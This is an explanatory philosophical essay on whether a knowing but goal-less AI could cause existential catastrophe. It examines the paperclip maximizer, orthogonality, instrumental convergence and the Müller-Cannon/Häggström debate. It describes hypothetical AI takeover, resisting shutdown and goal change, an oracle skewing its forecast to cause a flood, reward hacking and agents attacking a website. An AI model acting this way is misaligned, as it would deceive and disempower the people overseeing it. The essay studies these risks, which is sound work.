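# Could an AI that knows but has no goals cause a catastrophe?

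## Knowing, choosing means and having goals

Most arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe concern machines that pursue goals. The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine far more intelligent than humans whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This goal makes the machine dangerous, and its knowledge of physics and people helps it achieve the goal. If the danger comes from the goal, a machine that knew a great deal but had no goals might be safe. People could still consult it about diseases, floods or the likely effects of a policy.

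A base language model, which the first stage of training today's chatbots produces, takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word or fragment that might come next (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to build a far stronger machine of this general kind, called Scientist AI. Whether such a machine would be safe depends partly on what it means to know something without wanting anything, and the everyday word "intelligence" doesn't separate knowing from wanting.

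### Two kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, with confidence that matches how often they are true. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals. The introductory essay *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* assigns epistemic rationality to logic and probability theory, and instrumental rationality to decision theory.

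A person can be good at knowing the facts and bad at choosing means, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a drinker who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that holds petrol. Her plan fits her aim and her belief, but the belief is false. The article also describes a madman who wants a nuclear war and knows that a certain button will start one. His belief is true and his means are suitable, but some philosophers would still deny that he has any good reason to press the button, because they think reasons depend on what is really valuable. That is a richer notion of rationality than the one at issue here. The thinner notion is the useful one for working out what a machine will do, since a machine can plan well towards a terrible end.

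Levine makes the same division for machines. The same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A harmless goal doesn't guarantee safety, because a drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address will set the pizza down in traffic.

### Beliefs and goals as two functions

Decision theorists write the two parts down separately. Beliefs are a probability function P. It assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, so that someone who is 80% confident of rain gives rain the number 0.8, and the numbers for any full set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. Goals are a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental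 rationality, joins them. If action *a* leads to outcome x₁ in case event E₁ happens, to x₂ in case E₂ happens, and so on, then its expected utility is

EU(a) = P(E₁)·U(x₁) + P(E₂)·U(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)·U(xₙ)

and an instrumentally rational agent picks the action for which this sum is highest.

Suppose a system that monitors a river assigns a probability of 0.3 to a flood tonight. Opening a relief gate prevents the damage but causes a loss of 10 units. A flood with the gate shut causes a loss of 100. Keeping the gate shut therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, while opening it has a loss of 10 whether or not the river floods. Utility here is the negative of loss, so opening the gate has the higher expected utility. The same is true for any flood probability above 0.1, the point at which the two expected losses are equal.

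A saboteur, by contrast, wants the flood. He values a flooded valley at 100 and everything else at 0. His expected value is 30 with the gate shut and 0 with it open, so he should leave it shut. He and the river authority accept the same forecast but should do opposite things, so the forecast alone does not determine what to do. Adding more beliefs of the same sort does not help. It is also true that opening the gate would prevent the damage, but for the saboteur that is a reason to keep it shut.

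Critics of expected utility theory point to outcomes of infinite value, goods that nobody can compare, probabilities too vague for a single number, and people who reasonably dislike risk. These objections concern the form of P and U and how to combine them. The argument here requires only that P cannot rank actions by itself, and none of the critics' proposals changes that.

U need not be written down anywhere inside the agent. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern applies to any agent that can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, does not reverse its preferences abruptly when probabilities shift slightly, and does not change its ranking of two gambles when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Such an agent's preferences follow the expected value of some U, which is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. So "the system has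 a goal" can be a claim about a pattern in its choices, even if no line of its code contains the goal.

We also cannot determine an agent's goals from its choices alone because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of beliefs and goals. For example, a gatekeeper who leaves the gate shut may want the flood, or may dread it but think it has only a 5% chance of happening.

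A probability distribution can represent a goal as well as a belief, so the mathematical form alone does not show which it is. Levine describes active inference, a tradition from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. For example, a creature whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold "surprising" and puts on a coat. The distribution is a goal because the agent changes the world when an observation does not match it, whereas an epistemically rational system changes a belief that does not match an observation.

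### The paperclip maximizer and two theses about goals

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) briefly describes a paperclip maximizer. Well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, leaving it with the top goal of making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

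The story rests on two general claims, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) later stated. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee decent aims. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival, because those means are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine that only knows would be very good at prediction, which is one part of intelligence in this sense.

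Bostrom supports the orthogonality thesis by citing David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. The thesis does not depend on Hume's view, because even if some beliefs could motivate by themselves, an agent with a strong enough standing desire would keep acting on that desire. That reply does not work for a machine with no desires. If some truths motivated anyone who grasped them, a machine that excelled at finding truths might acquire motives that nobody had given it. This worry seems fairly weak for software, because a stored probability affects what a machine does only through another part of the system that turns probabilities into actions. Whether that part exists depends on how people built and trained the machine.

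### Three things "it cannot set its own goals" might mean

Goal-setting is choosing or revising one's own final goals. People sometimes offer the reassurance that AI is clever but cannot set its own goals. That claim could mean any of the following.

- **(a)** The system has no goals at all. It has a P and no U.
- **(b)** It has a goal that others gave it, and it cannot choose or revise that goal.
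- **(c)** It can work out means to an end but never acts on them.

Sense (b) offers almost no reassurance, because the paperclip maximizer itself fits it. Its goal came from its designers' error, and it would be just as dangerous if it were unable to think of another. Levine places some familiar cases on a scale of agency: a thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine pursues checkmate many moves ahead, and a human being chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for years. The chess engine plays to win even though it didn't choose that goal. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Levine reports that another AI agent had supplied the goal, so the "others" in sense (b) need not be people.

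Giving such a machine the power to revise its goals would not obviously help. Bostrom argues that an agent judges a change of final goal by the goals it has now, and by that standard the change is usually a loss. A paperclip maximizer that switched its goal to making staples would end up with fewer paperclips. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it, and he doubts that the argument applies neatly to humans, who may have no single top goal. For a machine with one clearly defined goal, though, having no reason to change it has much the same effect as being unable to.

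The flood gate illustrates sense (c). An operator types in the probability and the two costs, and the program prints "open the gate" and stops. The program uses a utility function, but the operator supplies it as part of the question. If the saboteur types in his own values, the same program prints "keep it shut". Nothing in the program favours either outcome, and the effect on the valley depends on who asks and whether anyone follows the advice.

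Sense (a) is the purest case and bears most directly on the hope for a safe machine. It is closer to sense (c) than it looks. The question "Which action has the highest expected utility for someone with these values?" has a true answer, and a machine good enough at finding true answers can find it. A very capable machine with no goals of its own can therefore plan on request, unless its builders prevent it from answering such questions.

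### Predictors, oracles, agents and scaffolds

Systems that only answer questions can work very differently inside. A predictor only takes a question and returns probabilities. A base language model is a predictor of text.

An oracle, in the sense used by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) in *Thinking inside the box*, is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions." This definition limits how the AI can act but not how it works internally, so an oracle may or may not have goals. They still found that controlling one presents considerable challenges. Bostrom had given a reason in 2003, when he suggested that a superintelligence on an isolated computer with only a text interface might persuade its handlers to release it. That worry assumes that the machine has a goal. In the same 2003 paper, he claimed that a general superintelligence would be capable of independent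 initiative and is better thought of as an autonomous agent than as a tool. But he asserted this more than he argued for it, and the claim is close to the point in dispute.

An agent is a system that selects its outputs for what they will bring about. A predictor and an agent can give the same answer for different reasons, but their answers can differ when an inaccurate one would better serve the agent's goal. Suppose the evidence supports a flood probability of 0.3, and the river authority leaves the gate shut if the forecast is below 0.1. A predictor returns 0.3. An agent whose goal was to cause the flood, and that could influence events only through its forecast, would do better to return 0.05. Both systems are oracles, and their answers might be identical for years on nights when the river is low.

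A scaffold is ordinary software that queries a model and acts on its answers. A short program could request a new forecast from the flood predictor every hour and open the gate whenever the predicted probability of a flood exceeds 0.1. The program contains no knowledge of rivers. Its threshold is the cost of opening the gate divided by the cost of the flood, 10/100, so one line of code outside the model encodes the river authority's goal. Together, the predictor and program act as an instrumentally rational agent would, though the predictor still has no goal.

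### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The paperclip story is about a larger disaster than a flooded valley. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently destroy most of that life's potential. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, either human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Besides extinction, Bostrom includes cases in which humanity survives but permanently stops developing, reaches an advanced state that is irreparably flawed, or reaches a promising state and later ruins it.

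*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples of catastrophe without extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Any assessment of a machine without goals should cover such cases, because even if the machine has no motive to turn the Earth into paperclips, a would-be dictator could use its answers to pursue his own goals.

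Greaves also raises a difficulty about what it takes to *bring about* a catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road may change which people are later born, and one of them may found a permanent tyranny a century later, but it seems odd to call the help a catastrophe. One remedy she considers is to count only causal chains that are reasonably predictable, or that would still lead to the same outcome if the starting conditions were slightly different. Every forecast people read similarly alters the future a little, and some harmless forecast will no doubt be among the remote causes of something terrible. The serious possibility is that a machine's answers could make an existential catastrophe substantially more likely, in a way that someone could have foreseen.

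## Where goals enter the paperclip argument

### The premises

The paperclip maximizer illustrates a more general argument that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom never stated this argument formally. One reconstruction has seven steps.

1. People build a machine far more intelligent than they are. This step needs no goal if "intelligence" means only knowledge and prediction.
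2. The machine has a final goal and chooses its actions to promote it. This is where the goal enters.
3. The goal leaves out most of what people value. This needs a goal, and the orthogonality thesis allows it to be a bad one.
4. Survival, resources and keeping its present goal would all help the machine, so it pursues them. This needs a goal, because a means has to be a means to something.
5. It pursues them so far that people lose what they live on, or it removes people who are in the way. This needs a goal that outweighs any concern for humans.
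6. People fail to stop it. This needs superior ability and also a goal, since a machine with no stake in the outcome would have no reason to resist when someone switched it off.
7. Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This needs no further goal, because the step only judges the outcome.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the six premises of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument. First, by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, building agents with the goals we want will be much harder than building agents with bad goals that still look attractive to use. Fourth, some of the agents with bad goals will seek power over humans. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power. Sixth, that loss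 will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's first premise is already about agents, and the second gives a reason to expect them, since people may find machines with goals more useful. So this version of the argument does not depend on intelligence producing goals by itself. Gallow asks why an intelligent machine should need desires at all, when it might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. He thinks the question is fair, but sets it aside and assumes desires for the rest of his paper.

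### What the argument loses without a goal

If a machine has no goals at all, which is sense (a) of "it cannot set its own goals", step 2 is false. The expected utility formula shows what follows. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes gives each of them the same utility, *c*. The probabilities add up to 1, so for every action *a*

EU(a) = P(E₁)·c + P(E₂)·c + … + P(Eₙ)·c = c

For an indifferent machine, seizing every steelworks on Earth, sitting idle and holding total power over the world all score *c*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves such systems out of his analysis because they have, in effect, no final goals and hardly count as agents. An indifferent machine could still do damage by accident, as a falling crane does, but it would have no reason to gather resources or to persist when people intervened. Steps 3 to 6 therefore fail along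 with step 2. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but this argument would no longer support it.

The argument still works if the machine has a goal in sense (b), one it cannot choose or revise, because step 2 does not specify where the goal came from. The paperclip maximizer never chose its goal, and the same is true of much existing AI. In reinforcement learning, designers write a formula that rewards certain results, and training adjusts the system to collect more reward. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, mentions video-game systems that learned to collect reward by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. These systems did not set their own goals, but they pursued the reward very competently.

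Sense (c) describes a machine that can work out means but never acts on them. Gallow divides step 4 into the claim that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them and the claim that the agent will try to get them. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine that only plans could correctly report that someone who wanted as many paperclips as possible would benefit from controlling the world's steel, but it would not try to take control of the steel. This breaks the argument only as long as nothing else acts on the machine's plans. If a person or a connected program carries them out, the combined system has a goal and step 2 is true of it.

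### Some goal is enough

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse being intelligent with wanting power. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself." He attributes humans' frequent desire to dominate each other to natural selection, a competitive process that shaped human brains but not machines. He developed the point in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. There he compares the fear to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will swoop down and carry off our cattle. He says a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners.

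Bostrom agrees with much of this. Pinker's separation of goals from intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis, which also implies that intelligence does not bring kindness. The paperclip maximizer has no desire to dominate. It takes over steelworks because it needs steel to make paperclips. The argument requires only a goal that more resources would help achieve, so Pinker being right about the psychology of primates would not refute it.

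His point does count against the stronger claim that a superintelligence must have goals. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. If he is right, step 2 does not follow from step 1, and someone has to give the machine a goal or its training has to produce one.

Pinker also calls the paperclip story self-refuting, along with similar stories such as one about a machine that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He argues that these stories assume that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains would make elementary mistakes about what its designers meant. For Pinker, understanding what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence.

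The first of these objections is a prediction about human caution, and Pinker tied it to slow progress. In 2015 he expected "plenty of time for feedback", and in 2018 he knew of no projects to build a general AI. Several leading companies are now openly trying to build one, so the prediction needs better support than he gave it. The objection about misunderstanding has a different problem. A machine could know that its designers didn't want the town flooded, but what it does with that knowledge depends on its goal. If its goal is only to keep the water at a certain level, knowing that people will object mainly helps it predict when they will interfere.

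### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A machine clever enough to escape human control might also be clever enough to see that its goal was a bad one. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this idea to object to the argument's logic. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

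Some critics think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim about control, they take it to mean general intelligence, which is the full range of human mental abilities and more of each. Bostrom defined superintelligence this way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. If the meaning shifts in this way, the argument's conclusion does not follow.

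Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People can reflect on their goals and change them. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, a superintelligence should be at least as good at this as people are, so it is no longer clear that any goal could be combined with any level of intelligence.

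Now suppose the intelligence in the argument is instrumental. The program AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it considers only the board. In a story by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a chess computer becomes dangerous once it looks beyond the board and notices that it needs electricity and that people could unplug it. Müller and Cannon compare the narrow view to that of a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and the wider view to that of a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and which battles matter. They argue that a machine that can widen its view far enough to think about electricity should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth doing, because they see no principled reason for it to stop just before that question.

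They illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved Go machine. For the standard argument to work, four thoughts must be accessible to it:

- it can win by bribing its human opponent, so it will rob a bank to pay her;
- it cannot win if someone turns it off;
- the more it dominates the world, the better its chances;
- it should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

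Ten other thoughts must be inaccessible. Six are about right and wrong: that superior play is more honourable than bribery, that the machine is responsible for its actions, that world domination may involve suffering and violate rights, that killing all humans is bad, all else being equal, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided. The other four are about goals and value in general: that some things are more important than winning at Go, that some goals are better than others, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that more overall utility is better than less. Müller and Cannon doubt that any notion of intelligence is broad enough to admit the four accessible thoughts and narrow enough to exclude these ten.

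The list mixes beliefs with decisions. A machine with no interest in Go could believe "I cannot win if someone turns me off," but it would conclude "So I will rob a bank" only if it already aimed to win.

Müller and Cannon consider whether an extra assumption could rescue the argument. One candidate is relativism, on which no goal is better than any other and there is nothing to reflect about. They reply that people who warn about AI have neither stated this assumption nor defended it. The other candidate is that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and still lack the motivation to act differently. It might, they add, "lack motivation altogether." They raise three questions about this proposal and leave them open:

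- Is moral insight possible without moral motivation?
- Is superintelligent AI without motivation possible?
- Would such an AI be an existential risk?

They conclude that there is no sound argument yet for existential risk from superintelligence. They still think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They also acknowledge that they may be wrong and that the stakes justify further work.

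### Knowing that a goal is bad

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. A paperclip maximizer that outwits humanity does so by being extremely good at getting paperclips. When a chess computer starts to reason about its power supply, it is still looking for a means to win. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

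He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, because by definition a system that couldn't would not be superintelligent. He is unsure how often it would do so, and thinks this may depend on its design. But he argues, as Bostrom had, that the machine would judge any new goal by its present one, so a paperclip maximizer would usually keep maximizing paperclips.

Häggström describes an exception in which a far more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer changes its final goal for a purely instrumental reason, which is that obeying will produce the most paperclips.

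He then distinguishes two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts on the Go machine's list are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since humans can think them. Strong accessibility depends on whether the thought is true, so a more intelligent machine would find it harder to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

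Whether "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is true depends on what "utility" means. If it means the number of Go games the machine wins, the claim is false, because killing everyone makes no difference to that score when the number of wins is held equal. If the claim means that the killing would leave less pleasure relative to suffering in the world, it may well be true, and the machine can know that it is. But we can't infer from that knowledge what the machine will do. Häggström imagines it responding "Yes, but so what", since it cares about winning at Go.

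I find this a convincing answer to the charge of equivocation.

Müller and Cannon ask where the line could fall between thoughts the machine can have and thoughts it can't. Häggström replies that there doesn't have to be a line, because the machine can think all fourteen thoughts and its goal determines which of them affect its actions.

In the same reply, the Go machine disregards the moral claim because it cares only about Go. A machine that cared about nothing would also disregard the fact that killing everyone would help it win. Häggström's remark that all intelligence serves some goal does not rule out such a machine, because the goal may belong to someone else. For example, a flood forecast serves the river authority's goal whether or not the forecaster has one. Häggström therefore restores the argument for machines that have goals, but does not show that a superintelligence must have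 them.

Häggström also names the conditions under which his reply would fail: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it held, the paperclip maximizer would probably give up paperclips. He admits that one of his arguments is slightly circular here. He had said that a machine that switched to a worthier goal could never have been a true paperclip maximizer, which assumes that stable final goals are possible. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if the Tall Order held, people might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

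Dung considers the idea that moral knowledge would lead to good behaviour, and finds it weak. Some philosophers suspect that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and cite the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung replies that this would at most mean a superintelligence would be excellent at moral reasoning, and that it might write the best ethics papers in the world without being motivated to follow them.

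The view that moral judgement necessarily motivates, which philosophers call internalism, does not help much either. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but feels no pull to follow it, a strict internalist says that she does not really judge that she ought to follow it. Likewise, if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not have prevented the deaths.

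The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's side is that human beings revise their goals. Dung suggests that the final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This is not very persuasive, since people sometimes starve themselves for a cause. His better explanation is that many AI systems get their final goals from a reward formula that is independent of their reasoning, and human goals may not work like that. For example, designers can train a very sophisticated system to maximize something as simple as a game score.

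It is less clear how well this carries over to systems that learn in other ways. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. An answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of what a system would do with real power, but this one fits poorly with the idea of a machine that follows one crude instruction and ignores everything else.

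Dung limits his defence of the orthogonality thesis to reinforcement learning. He notes a claim that systems trained purely by supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce correct answers from examples, cannot have goals. If that is right, his reasoning may not apply to them, or to base language models, which learn in much the same way.

### How far goals lead to power

Step 4 is less secure than the paperclip story suggests, even for machines with goals. Gallow tests it by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, and with four, at least 12.5%. An agent that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no use for advanced technology or hoarded resources, because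 acquiring them would delay the milk.

Gallow finds three tendencies. His agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. To illustrate the third, suppose the agent sees a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first only one time in ten and otherwise waits. But this tendency can also lead the agent to risk its survival. If a safe option leads to no further choices, while a round of Russian roulette gives survivors another choice, the agent leans towards roulette. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

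Thorstad adds that the argument needs much more than the claim that power is useful. Money would help most people achieve their goals, and most people try to earn some, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world, because they care about other things too. To cause a catastrophe, a machine must want power so much that it is willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown, which leaves no options. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. The same counting method then implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. Either the danger has an easy fix, or the number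 of available options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one such agents will prefer. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that finds most terrible wants a better chance of the few good ones.

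Near-absolute power is different because it would let an agent get almost exactly what it wants, whatever that is. Most agents with goals would find this tempting unless they already expected to do well or seeking it required large sacrifices. The thesis is therefore strongest for a machine like the paperclip maximizer, which has no serious rivals, and much weaker for one agent among many similarly powerful ones.

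## Whether inquiry needs goals of its own

The paperclip argument does not apply to a machine without goals, but such a machine may be impossible to build if finding the truth itself requires goals. Some philosophers think certain beliefs motivate people without help from any desire. Others think forming beliefs well is itself a way of pursuing a goal. In practice, a researcher also has to choose what to study and when to stop, and a machine without goals would seem to have no basis for choosing.

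### Beliefs that motivate

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." On his view, the belief that a glass contains water makes a thirsty person reach for it but does not move someone who has no desire for water. Humeans think the belief that something is good works the same way. A woman who believes it would be good to relieve a famine will send money only if she also wants to do good, or perhaps wants her neighbours to admire her. Humeans point to people with severe depression, who may still believe that their work and families matter but have no motivation to get out of bed.

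Kant thought that reason could move people by itself. Someone who recognises that he ought to keep a promise can keep it because he ought to, even if he would much rather not. Thomas Nagel defended a similar view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), partly by considering prudence. Suppose a woman learns that she will need Italian next year and starts studying, although this serves nothing she wants today. She may now want to study, but Nagel would say that this desire comes from seeing that she has a reason, so it can't explain why the reason moves her. A Humean would reply that she always wanted her future to go well.

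Suppose a machine concludes that it would be good to eradicate malaria. If Hume is right, this conclusion won't change its behaviour unless its builders or its training also gave it a desire to do good. If the Kantians are right, the conclusion alone might make it act. Moral conclusions that motivate by themselves might restrain a paperclip maximizer, but they would be a problem for people who want a machine with no goals, even if the conclusions were correct.

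Christine Korsgaard argued in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) that reasons motivate people insofar as those people are rational, and that rage or grief can stop reasons from motivating them. This Kantian claim is about beings who deliberate about what to do. A predictor that assigns a probability of 0.97 to "It would be good to eradicate malaria" has not deliberated about what to do, any more than when it assigns 0.97 to rain. A Kantian could say that the predictor lacks practical reason, or that it does not hold the moral belief, and on either account it has no motive. The dispute over the Kantian claim therefore matters mostly for machines that already choose actions.

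### Rational belief as a means to an end

Epistemic instrumentalism is a more direct challenge to the idea of a machine that knows but has no goals. Instrumentalists hold that believing what the evidence supports is rational because it is a good way to achieve a goal, usually that of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. If they are right, a machine without goals could not be epistemically rational.

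The philosopher Thomas Kelly attacked this view in 2003. A Harvard course handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), reconstructs his argument. When people offer each other evidence, they treat it as a reason for belief whatever the listener wants. An instrumentalist can explain this by saying that almost everyone wants true beliefs. Kelly replies that nobody wants the truth about everything. He had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, or whether a particular street in Bakersfield, California, was one-way. He also wanted not to know how a film he hadn't seen ended. Yet if a friend blurted out the ending, he would have an excellent reason to believe it, even though believing it would frustrate one of his goals.

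Instrumentalists can reply that Kelly does want the truth about the film but wants the surprise more. This does not help with Humphrey's siblings, where there is no rival goal. Instrumentalists can also say that trivial truths sometimes help us learn important ones, but only some trivial truths do. Finally, they can say that belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone who forms a belief takes on that aim. Kelly answers this last reply with an analogy. The aim of his heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that he has the aim of having a heart that pumps blood. Similarly, a predictor's function may be to give accurate answers even though it has no goals.

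Another reply is that theorists can judge beliefs by how well they serve the goal of truth, whether or not the believer has that goal. Kelly says this abandons instrumentalism, because what is instrumentally rational for someone depends on the goals she actually has. For machines, however, this standard is enough, because engineers can grade a forecasting system by how often it is right without assuming that it has the goal of being right.

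The handout also criticises Kelly for conflating having a reason to take the means to an end with being coherent in one's intentions. A person's intentions are incoherent if, for example, she intends to catch a train and believes she must leave now to catch it, but does not intend to leave. But beliefs are not intentions, so it is hard to see how a rule about intentions could settle what anyone should believe. This objection is to Kelly's terms, but it also makes instrumentalism harder to state.

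Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, notices that instrumentalists reason much like Bostrom. They say that believing what the evidence supports helps with almost any goal, as Bostrom says resources do. Some instrumentalists now appeal to the aims of groups instead of individuals. On their view, a flood forecaster with no goals could have accurate beliefs that serve the town's aims. Even if instrumentalism is true, it could at most show that a machine without goals shouldn't be called "rational". If it rains 70% of the times the machine forecasts a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated whether or not the machine wants them to be.

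### Updating and inquiring

The handout also discusses the philosopher Stephen Grimm's example of someone who lazily scans a desktop for specks of dust, loses concentration and decides that there are eighteen. Other people can fault this belief as a guess even though nobody cares about the number. Grimm thinks this is awkward for anyone who judges beliefs by their contribution to valuable truths. If only interesting truths have value, it is unclear why the guess deserves criticism, but it is implausible that every truth about dust has value. One response is to treat judging a belief and choosing what to find out as separate activities with different standards.

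Updating means revising beliefs in the light of given evidence. Suppose the chance of a flood tonight is 0.3. A gauge upstream reads "high" on 80% of nights that end in a flood and on 10% of other nights. It now reads "high". By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating,

P(flood | high) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77

This calculation does not depend on whether floods are good or bad. The same is true for a "low" reading, which would have lowered the probability to about 0.09.

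Inquiry includes deciding whether to read the gauge. As before, the river authority loses 10 units if it opens the relief gate and 100 if there is a flood. Without the gauge, the authority opens the gate and loses 10. With the gauge, it opens the gate only after a high reading, for an expected loss of 9.1. The reading is therefore worth up to 0.9 units to the authority. It is worth nothing to the saboteur who wants a flood, because he would leave the gate shut whatever the reading. Both would update on the reading in the same way, but only the authority has a reason to get it.

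A machine might avoid this dependence on goals by always looking for whatever would teach it the most. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty, which can be counted in bits. Learning whether the river floods tonight would provide about 0.88 bits, while learning the exact number of pebbles on the riverbed might provide more than 20. A machine that followed this rule would count the pebbles before finding out whether the river will flood. It would also have acquired the goal of gaining as many bits as possible.

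Inquiry can even conflict with updating beliefs on the available evidence. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), Jane Friedman imagines standing in Manhattan and counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. The street around her offers evidence about many other things, but she has to ignore most of it to keep count. The evidence she should attend to depends on what she is trying to find out.

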